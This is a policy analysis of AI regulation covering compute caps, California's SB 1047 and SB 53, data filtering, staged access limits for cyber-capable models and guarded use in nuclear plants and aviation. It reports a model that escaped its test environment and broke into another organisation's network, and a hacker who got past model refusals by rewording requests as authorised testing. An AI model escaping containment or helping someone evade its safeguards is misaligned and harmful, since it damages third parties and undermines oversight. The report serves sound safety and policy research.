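Researchers usually estimate g by finding models that reach the same test score with less and less compute, or by fitting a statistical model to scores, compute and release dates. Data are scarce because many developers don't publish their compute, and models soon get nearly every question right on any one test. The error bars on the pre-training estimates that Epoch AI collected run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. A margin of 10 would last 24 years at the lowest rate and about five months at the highest.

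Estimates based on thin data can be badly wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after a rival model, Grok 4, and matched its performance with about a fifth of the training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that a careless analysis would extrapolate this to a gain of 5^12, or about 240 million, times a year.

At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracked which model had reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far. This measures how fast developers catch up with existing models, which is probably easier than reaching a level for the first time. The 60× estimate may therefore be too pessimistic for a cap meant to prevent a danger that no model yet poses. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4× per year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

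There is also some evidence that a cap on compute would slow the algorithmic progress that weakens it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the older LSTM. According to Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Some innovations apparently help more as training runs get bigger, so part of the measured progress may come from scaling up old ideas, which a cap would stop. The results imply an efficiency gain of about 2.2-fold a year at 10^23 operations, and at that rate a tenfold margin would last nearly three years. But the largest experiments used only 10^18 operations, so this is a very long extrapolation. Better training data probably explains much of the remaining progress, and developers could keep improving their data under a cap.

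### When AI speeds up the research

The formula also assumes that g stays the same, and AI may be raising it. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Its estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks.

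METR measured how quickly one company's models improved, which is different from g. But if algorithmic efficiency did progress twice as fast, two years of gains would arrive in one. So g would be squared, from 3 to 9 or from 10 to 100, and every margin in the table would last half as long.

Treaty drafters also want to restrict research to keep g down. Under Scher and colleagues' plan, governments would ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence and check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would need some limits on research. He also warns that limits aimed at human researchers would work far less well once AI systems could do the research.

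Another option is to limit the compute that companies use for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that less than half of the acceleration came from AI assistance after accounting for growth in research compute. In his model, the pace of progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so cutting research compute by 90% with the same labour would reduce the pace to about 35% of what it was. A margin that would have lasted one year would then last nearly three. Regulators could count this compute too, although they would have to tell experiments apart from a company's other computing.

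### Ways around a compute cap

Post-training can add a lot of capability for comparatively little compute. Epoch AI cites research that found individual post-training techniques gave gains equivalent to multiplying training compute by 5 to 30. A single tenfold gain would use up a margin of 10 as soon as somebody discovered it. Ho's estimate of g is already meant to include such gains, so a regulator shouldn't count them twice. But they come in jumps, which a yearly average hides.

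Post-training can also produce a better model with less training compute than its predecessor. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. SB 53 partly addresses this by counting fine-tuning towards its threshold of 10^26 operations, and MIRI's separate cap on post-training goes further.

A training cap also leaves out the compute used to run a model, and using more of it can raise performance considerably. Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, was still improving when it reached the AI Security Institute's token limit. Running a model is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates from the falling prices of open-weight models that the algorithms for running them become about 3 times as efficient each year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*,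 combines this kind of evidence with training estimates and gets about 2.5, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. Barnett notes that very heavy use might still require a large cluster of chips, which governments would already be monitoring.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the stronger model's capabilities and took 3% of the compute. Developers usually count only the compute for the small model, and SB 53's definition of a frontier model does not mention the compute used to train the stronger one. At 3% of the compute, distillation would use up a 33-fold safety margin in a compute cap. However, it mostly helps developers catch up with the stronger model, so it weakens a cap much less if no dangerous model exists yet.

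A determined developer could also split a large training run among many small clusters, each below the size that governments monitor. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering their maximum size, but a lower maximum would bring more chip owners under surveillance.

### SB 1047's two thresholds

SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, shows how a threshold can change over time. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill covered a new model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at the average market price of cloud computing. It also covered versions of such a model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. From 2027 a new state agency would have set the number of operations, but the $100 million threshold would have stayed in the law.

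A new model was covered only if it passed both thresholds, so a developer could avoid coverage by staying below either one. Suppose that 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million in the first year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing power per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, $100 million would buy about 3.7 × 10^26 operations five years later, and a developer could use that many without being covered. At g = 3, a capability that first took 10^26 operations would by then take only about 4 × 10^23. A developer could therefore use about 900 times the computation needed for that capability and still not be covered.

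Lowering the threshold for the number of operations would not have helped much, because any run that cost less than $100 million would still have been exempt. The legislature could have let the agency lower the dollar figure too, but then companies would have been less certain whether the law covered them.

An earlier version relied on judgement, letting a developer avoid many of the duties by determining that a model would not come close to having a hazardous capability. According to the California Legislature's summary, this determination had to allow for "a reasonable margin for safety" and for changes after training. The rule was conservative in spirit, but the summary gives no unit for the margin, so an inspector could not have checked it with a formula.

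SB 53 drops the cost test and counts only operations when it defines a frontier model. Its drafters originally wanted to let officials adjust the definition by regulation. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, they replaced this power with yearly recommendations to the legislature, so changing the threshold of 10^26 operations now takes a new law.

### Margins in developers' own policies

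AI companies once wrote similar numbers into their safety policies. The numbers were based on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If methods become twice as efficient, a run of 10^25 operations counts as 2 × 10^25. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) called for new dangerous-capability evaluations after every fourfold increase in effective compute, with a sixfold safety buffer so that the tests would give a warning well before a model reached the next level of danger. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (2023) called for new tests after every twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework (2024) aimed for new tests after every sixfold increase.

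These intervals were short. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. If efficiency also grows tenfold a year, effective compute grows 41-fold a year. A developer would then reach a fourfold increase in about four and a half months and a sixfold increase in under six months.

Effective compute solves the problem of drift in principle, because it rises as methods improve. But someone has to estimate the improvement, so no one can simply count effective compute. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic's policy included an informal estimate that post-training gains were threefold a year, with no reasoning to support it.

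OpenAI and Google DeepMind dropped their fixed multiples when they revised their policies in 2025. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they decide that a model has changed enough to need new disclosures, but it lets them choose the threshold instead of setting a fixed multiple.

### Filtering hazardous text out of the data

A limit on training data can target one danger without reducing a model's other abilities. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained on little text about hazardous biology would still lack that knowledge after someone later tried to train it on the subject. Such resistance matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify.

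The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. Their strict filter removed every document containing at least two suspicious terms from a list that another AI model had compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. This removed about 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in the final stage. A milder version used a small classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the final stage and restored those it classified as harmless, so only 5% were removed. The strict filter therefore had a kind of safety margin, because it removed nearly twice as much final-stage text as the milder one. Filtering used less than 1% of the compute needed for training.

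The researchers tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on subjects such as dual-use virology. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general knowledge.

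The researchers then tried to teach the models what they had missed, with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology. The filtered models resisted much of this training. Safeguards that developers add after training typically fail within several hundred steps. Circuit breaking, one such safeguard, scrambles the model's internal processing of a forbidden topic. It wore off quickly even when the further training used ordinary Wikipedia articles.

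Filtering did not help when the researchers gave a model a scientific abstract that contained the answer, because the model could read it there, as it could if it had a search engine. Circuit breaking did help, so the two safeguards had partly different weaknesses, as defence in depth requires. But no model withstood further training and supplied text together. The researchers point out that anyone who can find the right text could also read it without the model, so the model may not add much in such cases.

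The results are encouraging for this kind of knowledge at this scale. The questions cover facts related to biological weapons but do not test whether a model could help someone make one. The models were also small, and the researchers stopped scaling up training once a model reached 50% on the original test. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology that remained in the training data.

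A regulator requiring such filters would also have to know which knowledge is hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues could build their word list because experts had already assembled documents on biological threats. Such a filter could not have removed Claude Mythos Preview's security skills, because they grew out of abilities such as coding, which a developer could hardly remove and still have a useful model.

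## Limits on who gets access to a model

When developers cannot keep a dangerous ability out of a model, they can still limit who uses it. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Google did something similar with Gemini 4 Carbon in October. A developer can set such a limit without knowing what the model can do, because it only has to count and check people. It starts with a small group, watches what happens and lets more people in as it gains experience.

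### The comparison with siting a reactor

The old American siting rule set a minimum distance between a reactor and the nearest town, whereas an access limit restricts the number of people who could misuse the model. If 1 in 100,000 users would try to do serious harm, a group of 10,000 users would contain 0.1 such people on average, and a group of 100 million would contain 1,000. Vetting should also reduce that fraction.

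Building a reactor far from a town makes an accident less severe for the people who live there. Giving fewer people access to a model makes misuse less likely but no less severe, because a single user can use it to attack a hospital on another continent.

Klyman and Piliero explain in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) why nuclear controls are also easier to enforce. Other countries can fairly easily notice a shipment of reactors, fuel or centrifuges, but very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it openly. Nuclear regulators can also separate peaceful from military work, because a power station can run without bomb-grade uranium. The same AI model that helps a chemist design a drug might help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, so a developer who wants to keep the peaceful uses has to judge the user.

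### From internal use to public release

The strictest limit is to keep a model inside the company that developed it. The company knows its own staff, can monitor them and can switch the model off. But this is also when the company knows least about the model, and it may already be giving the model demanding work. According to KIberblick's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), an article on a German news site, Google reported that Carbon worked for days at a time on complex tasks for Google's own teams.

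Limiting access to staff protects against bad users but does little if the model itself causes the harm. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by an American consultancy, describes the "Hugging Face incident" of July 2026, in which a model discovered new software vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network. A developer can shut down a model after such an intrusion but can't undo the intrusion. A rule that applied only from release would miss harm of this kind, so a conservative rule has to start with the first internal use. It would also have to limit what the model can connect to, because the model could cause harm even if every employee behaved perfectly.

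Before giving outsiders access to a model, a developer has to know who they are, what they want it for and whether they can keep the access to themselves. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* sets out the terms on which Google gives selected organisations early access to its models for cyber defence. Google checks each applicant's security history and ethical record. Members may give access only to their own security, incident response or penetration testing teams (penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). They must use phishing-resistant logins and track what their employees do, and they may not share or resell access. Google could cut off a member that broke these terms, but it couldn't take back what the member had already learned from the model.

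In a staged release, the developer admits larger and larger groups of users and looks for harm before each step. If n users have done no serious harm, a standard statistical rule of thumb gives about 95% confidence that the rate of harmful users is below 3/n, because at that rate the chance of seeing none would be (1 − 3/n)^n, or about 5%. If the next group is M times as large, it should contain fewer than about 3M harmful users. A tenfold increase could therefore admit up to about 30 harmful users, and a thousandfold increase up to about 3,000, regardless of the first group's size.

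This calculation assumes that new users resemble earlier ones and that the developer would have noticed any harm, but neither assumption is reliable. Vetted security teams are much less likely than the public to attack anyone, so finding no harm from their use is weak evidence that a public release would be safe.

A developer can reverse a staged release as long as the model runs only on computers it controls. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes such a reversal. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a government order to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company announced the same day that it was disabling both models for every customer, because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic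 Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality.

Identity checks can also let a developer offer a model to everybody while reserving its riskiest functions for people it has vetted. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*. Fable 5.1, which has been open to the public since September 1, 2026, declines high-risk requests about cybersecurity and the life sciences or passes them to Anthropic's Opus models. Mythos 5.1 relaxes those safeguards for vetted defenders and researchers. The developer has to list the sensitive functions in advance, so it can miss a danger nobody has thought of.

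Limiting access spares the developer from having to guess a user's intentions from the wording of a request. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker with poor technical discipline who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He presented his requests as authorised security testing. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he reworded the request and carried on. A check on who he was and whose systems he had permission to test would have been harder to get past.

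All of these limits fail if somebody steals the weights. A thief can run the model without being vetted or monitored and copy it any number of times, and the developer can't undo any of this. To guard against theft, a developer needs to know where the weights are and who can copy them, but not what the model can do.

A terabyte of weights takes about 2.2 hours to send at one gigabit per second, but about three months at one megabit per second. A strict cap on outgoing data would therefore give the developer time to notice a theft, although a thief could compress the file or carry out a hard drive. Transfer time depends on file size and connection speed in the same way for every model, so this is one of the few places where AI has something like a stable design parameter. The cap would be easier to keep for a model with a few dozen customers than for one with millions, because the model's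 answers also count as outgoing data.

### What the limited releases taught

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave access to about 50 organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's document of the same name, lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. The partners would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. According to an unofficial summary of the model's documentation, automated classifiers monitored for misuse but did not block the partners' requests.

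Outsiders disagreed about whether the secrecy was justified. The software developer Simon Willison supported it on launch day in a post titled *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). InfoQ (2026) reported that some Reddit users wondered if it was marketing, and recalled that OpenAI had announced and withheld GPT-2 years earlier. Such doubts are hard to settle because few people can test the model.

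By June 2 the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, and required each to meet its security standards before getting access. The new group included suppliers of power, water and healthcare, which the first group had mostly lacked. The partners' work also showed that checking, reporting and fixing flaws now took longer than finding them, which a laboratory test of the model would hardly have revealed. Anthropic therefore planned to shift its support towards those tasks.

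The partners' experience was much less informative about misuse, because Anthropic had chosen people who were unlikely to misuse the model. On June 2 Anthropic still wrote that, to its knowledge, no developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such capabilities. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public, relying largely on tests of the safeguards. Anthropic reports that the US and British governments, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat them without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards across a wide range of requests. But Anthropic expected that somebody would eventually find one, so it also monitored use and kept customer data for 30 days to investigate attacks.

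The step was also much larger than the fourfold expansion from 50 partner organisations to 200, since Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The clean record of a few hundred organisations could not have justified that step without strong evidence about the safeguards.

Google's release of Carbon was faster. On October 28, 2026, it announced that selected cyber defenders would get the model that week, with more to follow through the Fairwind Program. The programme already had more than 650 partners, including governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms, according to Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. KIberblick reports that Google said it was taking part in voluntary government testing and wanted to adjust its safeguards before a wider release, for which it set no date. On November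 10 it opened Carbon to developers, businesses and subscribers to a plan that starts at $100 a month, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*.

Thirteen days is very little time to learn from users, and most of what Google reported about Carbon's behaviour predates that period. *Google debuts flagship Gemini 4 Carbon model with cybersecurity upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Google teams using the model for live coding saw nearly 80% fewer alerts about misaligned behaviour. In Google's own tests, Carbon also made about half as many unsupported claims as its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. At the time of the announcement, nobody outside the programme could check these figures.

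Argon offers better evidence that early access helps defenders. On August 19, the security company Wiz used it to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. Google released Argon to the public on October 13, so Wiz had a head start of almost two months.

### How long an access limit lasts

An access limit protects people only until someone outside it has an equally capable model. A rival developer could end that protection by releasing such a model, although it may limit access too. In September 2026 Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber beat Claude Mythos 5 on a test of finding vulnerabilities, according to SC Media, but Google also limited access to its model, offering it through the Fairwind Program.

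An open-weight release is worse for limits on access because the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model, as the AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Users can also remove the safeguards trained into the model. Some open-weight models have few safeguards to begin with. When SaferAI, a nonprofit, gave GLM-5.2 a set of risky tasks in cybersecurity and biology, the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

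The lag between closed and open-weight models therefore gives a rough estimate of how long a limit lasts. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time from the release of the first public closed model with at least the same overall score to the day the open-weight model's weights became public. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind at its release, but this matters less because a limit ends when the first open-weight model catches up.

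Open-weight models take longer to catch up in cybersecurity. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months for two earlier open-weight models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 7-month figure came from tests of long attacks, which AISI considers weaker evidence because it had fewer of them.

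If these lags had applied to Mythos Preview, its limit would have lasted as follows:

| Measure | Lag | End of a limit that began on April 7, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score, Kimi K3.1 Pro (Raschka) | 64 days | June 10 |
| Overall score, DeepSeek-R1 (Raschka) | 130 days | August 15 |
| Cyber tests (AISI) | 4 to 7 months | August 7 to November 7 |
| Cyber index (Lee and Barry) | 6 to 7 months | October 7 to November 7 |

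Anthropic restricted the model because of its security skills, so the two cyber rows are the better guide. Raschka's figures also leave out unreleased models, so the time from a developer's first private use of a model to an open-weight equivalent is probably longer than they show. A cautious regulator would still plan on about four months, because that is the low end of AISI's range and the lag had been shrinking.

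The limit on access to Mythos-level abilities may already have ended. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) judges that GLM-5.3 has crossed the threshold that made Mythos Preview seem so dangerous. His dates imply that its weights were public by about early September, about five months after Anthropic's announcement. Z.ai had also delayed their release, and *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying an open release. So even developers who plan to publish their weights can release a model in stages, but they can't undo publication.

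Later events provide some evidence about whether the limit was worth having. Lambert, who follows open models closely but is not a security expert, noticed little change in the first month. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". By October 30 he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and he thought "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive change in how the industry works with software. The comparison also understates the case for the limit, because by September defenders had been using Mythos-level models for five months, preparation they would not have had in April.

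A head start helps defenders protect users only if the fixes reach those users. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. So a defender who uses a head start to fix a flaw can create a new danger by publishing the fix too long before users receive it.

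### Who decides and who is left out

Access limits give a lot of power to the developer, which keeps full use of the model and chooses which other organisations may use it. Several of Glasswing's launch partners are among the largest technology companies, and Google tells organisations that want to join Fairwind to contact their Google Cloud account team. A developer could favour its customers and leave out its competitors.

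Governments can misuse the same controls. The June order to Anthropic sorted people by nationality, covered the company's own foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic replied that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent and fair process based on law and technical facts.

A regulator could address part of this by publishing the criteria for access and hearing appeals from organisations that a developer turns away. The developer would still have its own advantage. That advantage is temporary if open-weight models catch up within months, but even a few months of exclusive use could be valuable to a company whose model speeds up its research.

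The limits also keep good tools from people who need them. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but in June it had about 200 partners. The best reply is that a few partners can protect many people, because when a company such as Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw, its customers get the repair without using the model. Anthropic estimates that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But a partner's repairs do little for a hospital whose weakness is in software it wrote or configured itself. Defenders can use open-weight models in the meantime, and AISI points out that these can run without sending any data to the developer.

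Uren thinks governments should concentrate on stronger cyber defences, because keeping dangerous models away from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". He is right about any ability that an open-weight model already has, since a limit on access to equally capable models then mainly restricts people who obey the rules. Until an open-weight model catches up, a limit gives defenders time to strengthen their defences, provided they get access much sooner than the public. If a regulator plans on four months, it should admit most of the defenders in the first two or three, because fixing flaws and delivering the repairs takes time.

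## Limits on where and how AI is used

Limits on how AI is used can last longer than limits on who can access it, because they apply to the organisation using the model. Access limits lose their purpose once anyone can download an equally capable model. For example, a chemical plant needs a permit whether its software comes from a vetted supplier or a free download, and inspectors know where the plant is.

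The usual tool is the operational design domain, which sets out the conditions in which a system is designed and permitted to work. The idea comes from self-driving cars. A car might be approved for motorways in clear weather, but this would not imply that it was safe on city streets or in snow. The limit is conservative if the domain is narrower than the conditions in which the car seems to work. For example, a car that has driven safely in light rain might still be restricted to dry roads.

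### What a fixed use restores

If an AI system has one function, its hazards follow from that function and from where people use it. A tool that sets drug doses, for instance, can give too much, too little, the wrong drug or nothing, however the model inside it works. Critics object that engineers cannot list the hazards of an AI model. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, see the same difficulty with general-purpose models, because engineers would have to consider everything a model might do and everywhere it might do it.

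Limiting AI to a narrow use can also remove hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a medical advice system never needs instructions for making chemical weapons, so its designers can stop it from sending the underlying model requests for them.

Engineers also have to freeze the model, because tests of one version may not hold for the next. With the model, the task and the environment all fixed, they can draw up a list of hazards again. They can often also find a stable design parameter outside the model. If an AI system controls the cooling of a steel vessel, for example, the vessel fails at the same temperature whichever model is used. Engineers still can't calculate how often the model will make each mistake on the list.

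### One assessment for each use

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposes extending operational design domains from cars to AI in general. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, not a generic vehicle. Khlaaf therefore thinks it is unproductive to start by evaluating a general model for every conceivable task. A company that wanted to use one model in several fields would need a separate risk assessment for each field.

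The assessment describes the use under five headings: the field of application, the people involved, the part of the system where a problem could start, protected characteristics such as race and age, and the organisation's assets. Assessors work through the entries under each heading and ask what could go wrong when they interact. Khlaaf's sample lists contain 17 fields, 16 roles for people, 17 parts of the system, 19 protected characteristics and 7 kinds of asset, which makes about 615,000 combinations. Specifying only the field reduces this to about 36,000. Most of those would be irrelevant to any one product, but the number of possible combinations helps explain why Khlaaf calls the risks of a general model with no stated use "intractable".

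One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin cancer classifier whose training data did not properly represent some groups of patients. The classifier could miss cancers in people who aren't white. Khlaaf rates this hazard's severity as "critical", the second worst of four levels, and its frequency as "probable", the second highest of five.

The severity levels have written definitions, but frequency is a matter of judgement. Khlaaf leaves estimating likelihood to future research, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. The method is therefore better at finding hazards than at showing they are rare enough to accept.

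McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this kind of work "downstream" safety because it examines a system where it is used. "Upstream" safety work examines a general model before anyone has chosen a use for it, for example to find out whether it could help someone make a bioweapon.

The paper gives the example of one humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home, it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers would limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people most at risk are maintenance workers, who need to be able to switch off its autonomy before they start work. Both rules depend on the workplace, so nobody could derive them by studying the robot alone.

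Upstream test results can look very poor by downstream standards. In some tests, attempts to get past a model's safeguards succeed tens of per cent of the time. Engineers of safety-critical systems may aim for no more than one unsafe failure in a million hours. McDermid and colleagues point out that this gap matters more in some uses than others. A model that often complies with malicious requests might do no harm in a controller that accepts only sensor readings.

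Upstream work can still help downstream engineers. If developers find that a model performs badly on data unlike its training data, engineers who plan to move a car from France to Germany can check whether the road signs in the two countries differ in size or meaning.

But assessing a component without knowing its use is hard even in ordinary engineering. One of the three authors advised on an electric motor for cars. The carmaker might mount one motor on the rear axle, mount one at each wheel, or choose among several other arrangements. Analysing all of these was more complex than analysing one settled design, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

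### AI in nuclear plants and aircraft

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has commissioned two studies of AI from Adelard, a safety consultancy. In one, *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), the consultants judged that ONR's safety principles were strong but that inspectors would need new guidance to apply them to AI. For example, the principles call for complete checking of the finished software, and it was unclear how anyone could do that for a system with so many possible inputs.

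Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) is blunter. It concludes that an AI component cannot currently be made as reliable as conventional software. But the consultants still think that AI could be acceptable in some nuclear operations, because the licence holder has to justify the whole system and not just the model. They describe three possible grounds:

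- The plant stays safe whatever the AI does.
- Other equipment, or people, stop the AI's mistakes from causing harm.
- The AI prevents more serious risks than it creates, as a robot might if it replaced a person in a dangerous area.

The amount of evidence a licence holder must provide depends largely on how much the AI is allowed to do. Adelard describes four levels of autonomy. At the lowest, the AI only gives operators information. At the second it gives advice, at the third it takes limited control, such as setting the flow through one pipe, and at the fourth it plans complex actions across several systems. Adelard recommends working out how to approve AI up to limited control before attempting full autonomy. For now, Adelard expects fully autonomous systems to be acceptable only where nothing they can do is unsafe, such as a robot in an enclosed space.

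An AI system that only gives advice can still be dangerous. Operators who have seen it get many easy cases right may trust it on a hard one, and a company may have bought it to employ less skilled operators.

Both studies generally assume that the model stops learning before the plant starts to use it. Even a deliberate update requires extensive retesting, because changing the training data to correct one mistake can alter the model's behaviour on every other input.

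Stating the domain is also harder than for ordinary equipment. Conventional software should work across its whole permitted range, but an AI model usually works best on the inputs that were most common in its training data. The stated domain must therefore include how often each kind of input occurs, as well as the limits. A slowly degrading sensor can make the model less accurate even if every reading stays within the limits. Software that checks for such changes depends on the same training data, and Adelard advises against relying heavily on such software. Sometimes it is easier to change the surroundings, for instance by installing lights so a camera never has to work in the dark.

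Aviation is moving toward similar limits. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that developers train in advance and freeze before approval. Applicants have to define the operational design domain and show that their data represent it. The agency's first formal proposals on AI, opened for consultation in November 2025, build on that paper. They cover systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leave more autonomous ones for later. The proposals would supplement aviation's process rules for ordinary software.

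### Keeping the safety function away from the AI

Regulators cannot get the confidence they need just by testing an AI system for longer. Aircraft designers have to keep catastrophic failures to about one per billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that showing this by testing alone would take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years, and more than a century even with 1,000 copies running at once. Conventional flight software needs far less testing because engineers understand how it works, but nobody understands a neural network that well.

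Bloomfield and Rushby therefore prefer to trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler equipment, which they call guards. A drone flown by AI, for example, might carry a conventional navigation system that takes over if the drone leaves its permitted airspace.

Nuclear plants already have layers like this. An ordinary control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes if the plant starts to leave its safe range, and a shutdown system stops the plant if it crosses a safety limit. Only the shutdown system has to guarantee that the plant meets its safety target. The other layers reduce how often the shutdown system has to act.

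Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, explain how a company could add AI to such a plant. The company keeps its old controller and independent shutdown system, and adds the AI and a monitor that watches the state of the plant. In every control cycle, the monitor selects the AI or the old controller to run the process next. If the AI performs badly, the old controller takes over, and if that isn't enough, the shutdown system stops the plant. The company has to show that neither the AI nor the monitor can interfere with the shutdown system, but it doesn't have to prove that the AI behaves well.

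Winther and Fredriksen describe the AI's mistakes in this arrangement as a problem of reliability, not safety, because they lead to unnecessary shutdowns instead of accidents. This distinction is slightly too simple, because mistakes that make the plant need its shutdown system more often also make accidents more likely. Suppose the shutdown system fails once in every 10,000 times it has to act. If the plant needs it once a year, an accident should happen about once in 10,000 years. If a bad AI system makes the plant need it once a week, an accident should happen about once in 190 years. The monitor and the old controller are supposed to prevent this, but a regulator should still limit how many shutdowns the AI may cause before the company has to disconnect it.

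Some plants have no separate shutdown system and rely on the controller itself to keep the process safe. The company must then show that the monitor will detect a problem in time, that the old controller can recover when it takes over, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old controller fail. Winther and Fredriksen think this is often feasible, but only if the process changes slowly enough for the switch to work.

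They would even let the AI keep learning while in use, since their safety argument treats it as a black box. Adelard is much warier of continuous learning, but would accept it where the plant can tolerate anything the AI might later do, which a good enough guard makes possible.

Simple guards also address the worry that AI safeguards could fail together, because a temperature switch has no training that could go wrong. Engineers still have to look for other shared causes of failure, such as a flood that disables both the controller and the switch.

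This approach works best when a simple instrument can detect the danger. A thermometer can show that a vessel is too hot, but no comparable device can detect that an object in front of a car is a person. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona first detected a woman walking with a bicycle 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her. Its system classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle, something else and unknown, so it never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same perception system could have made the same mistake.

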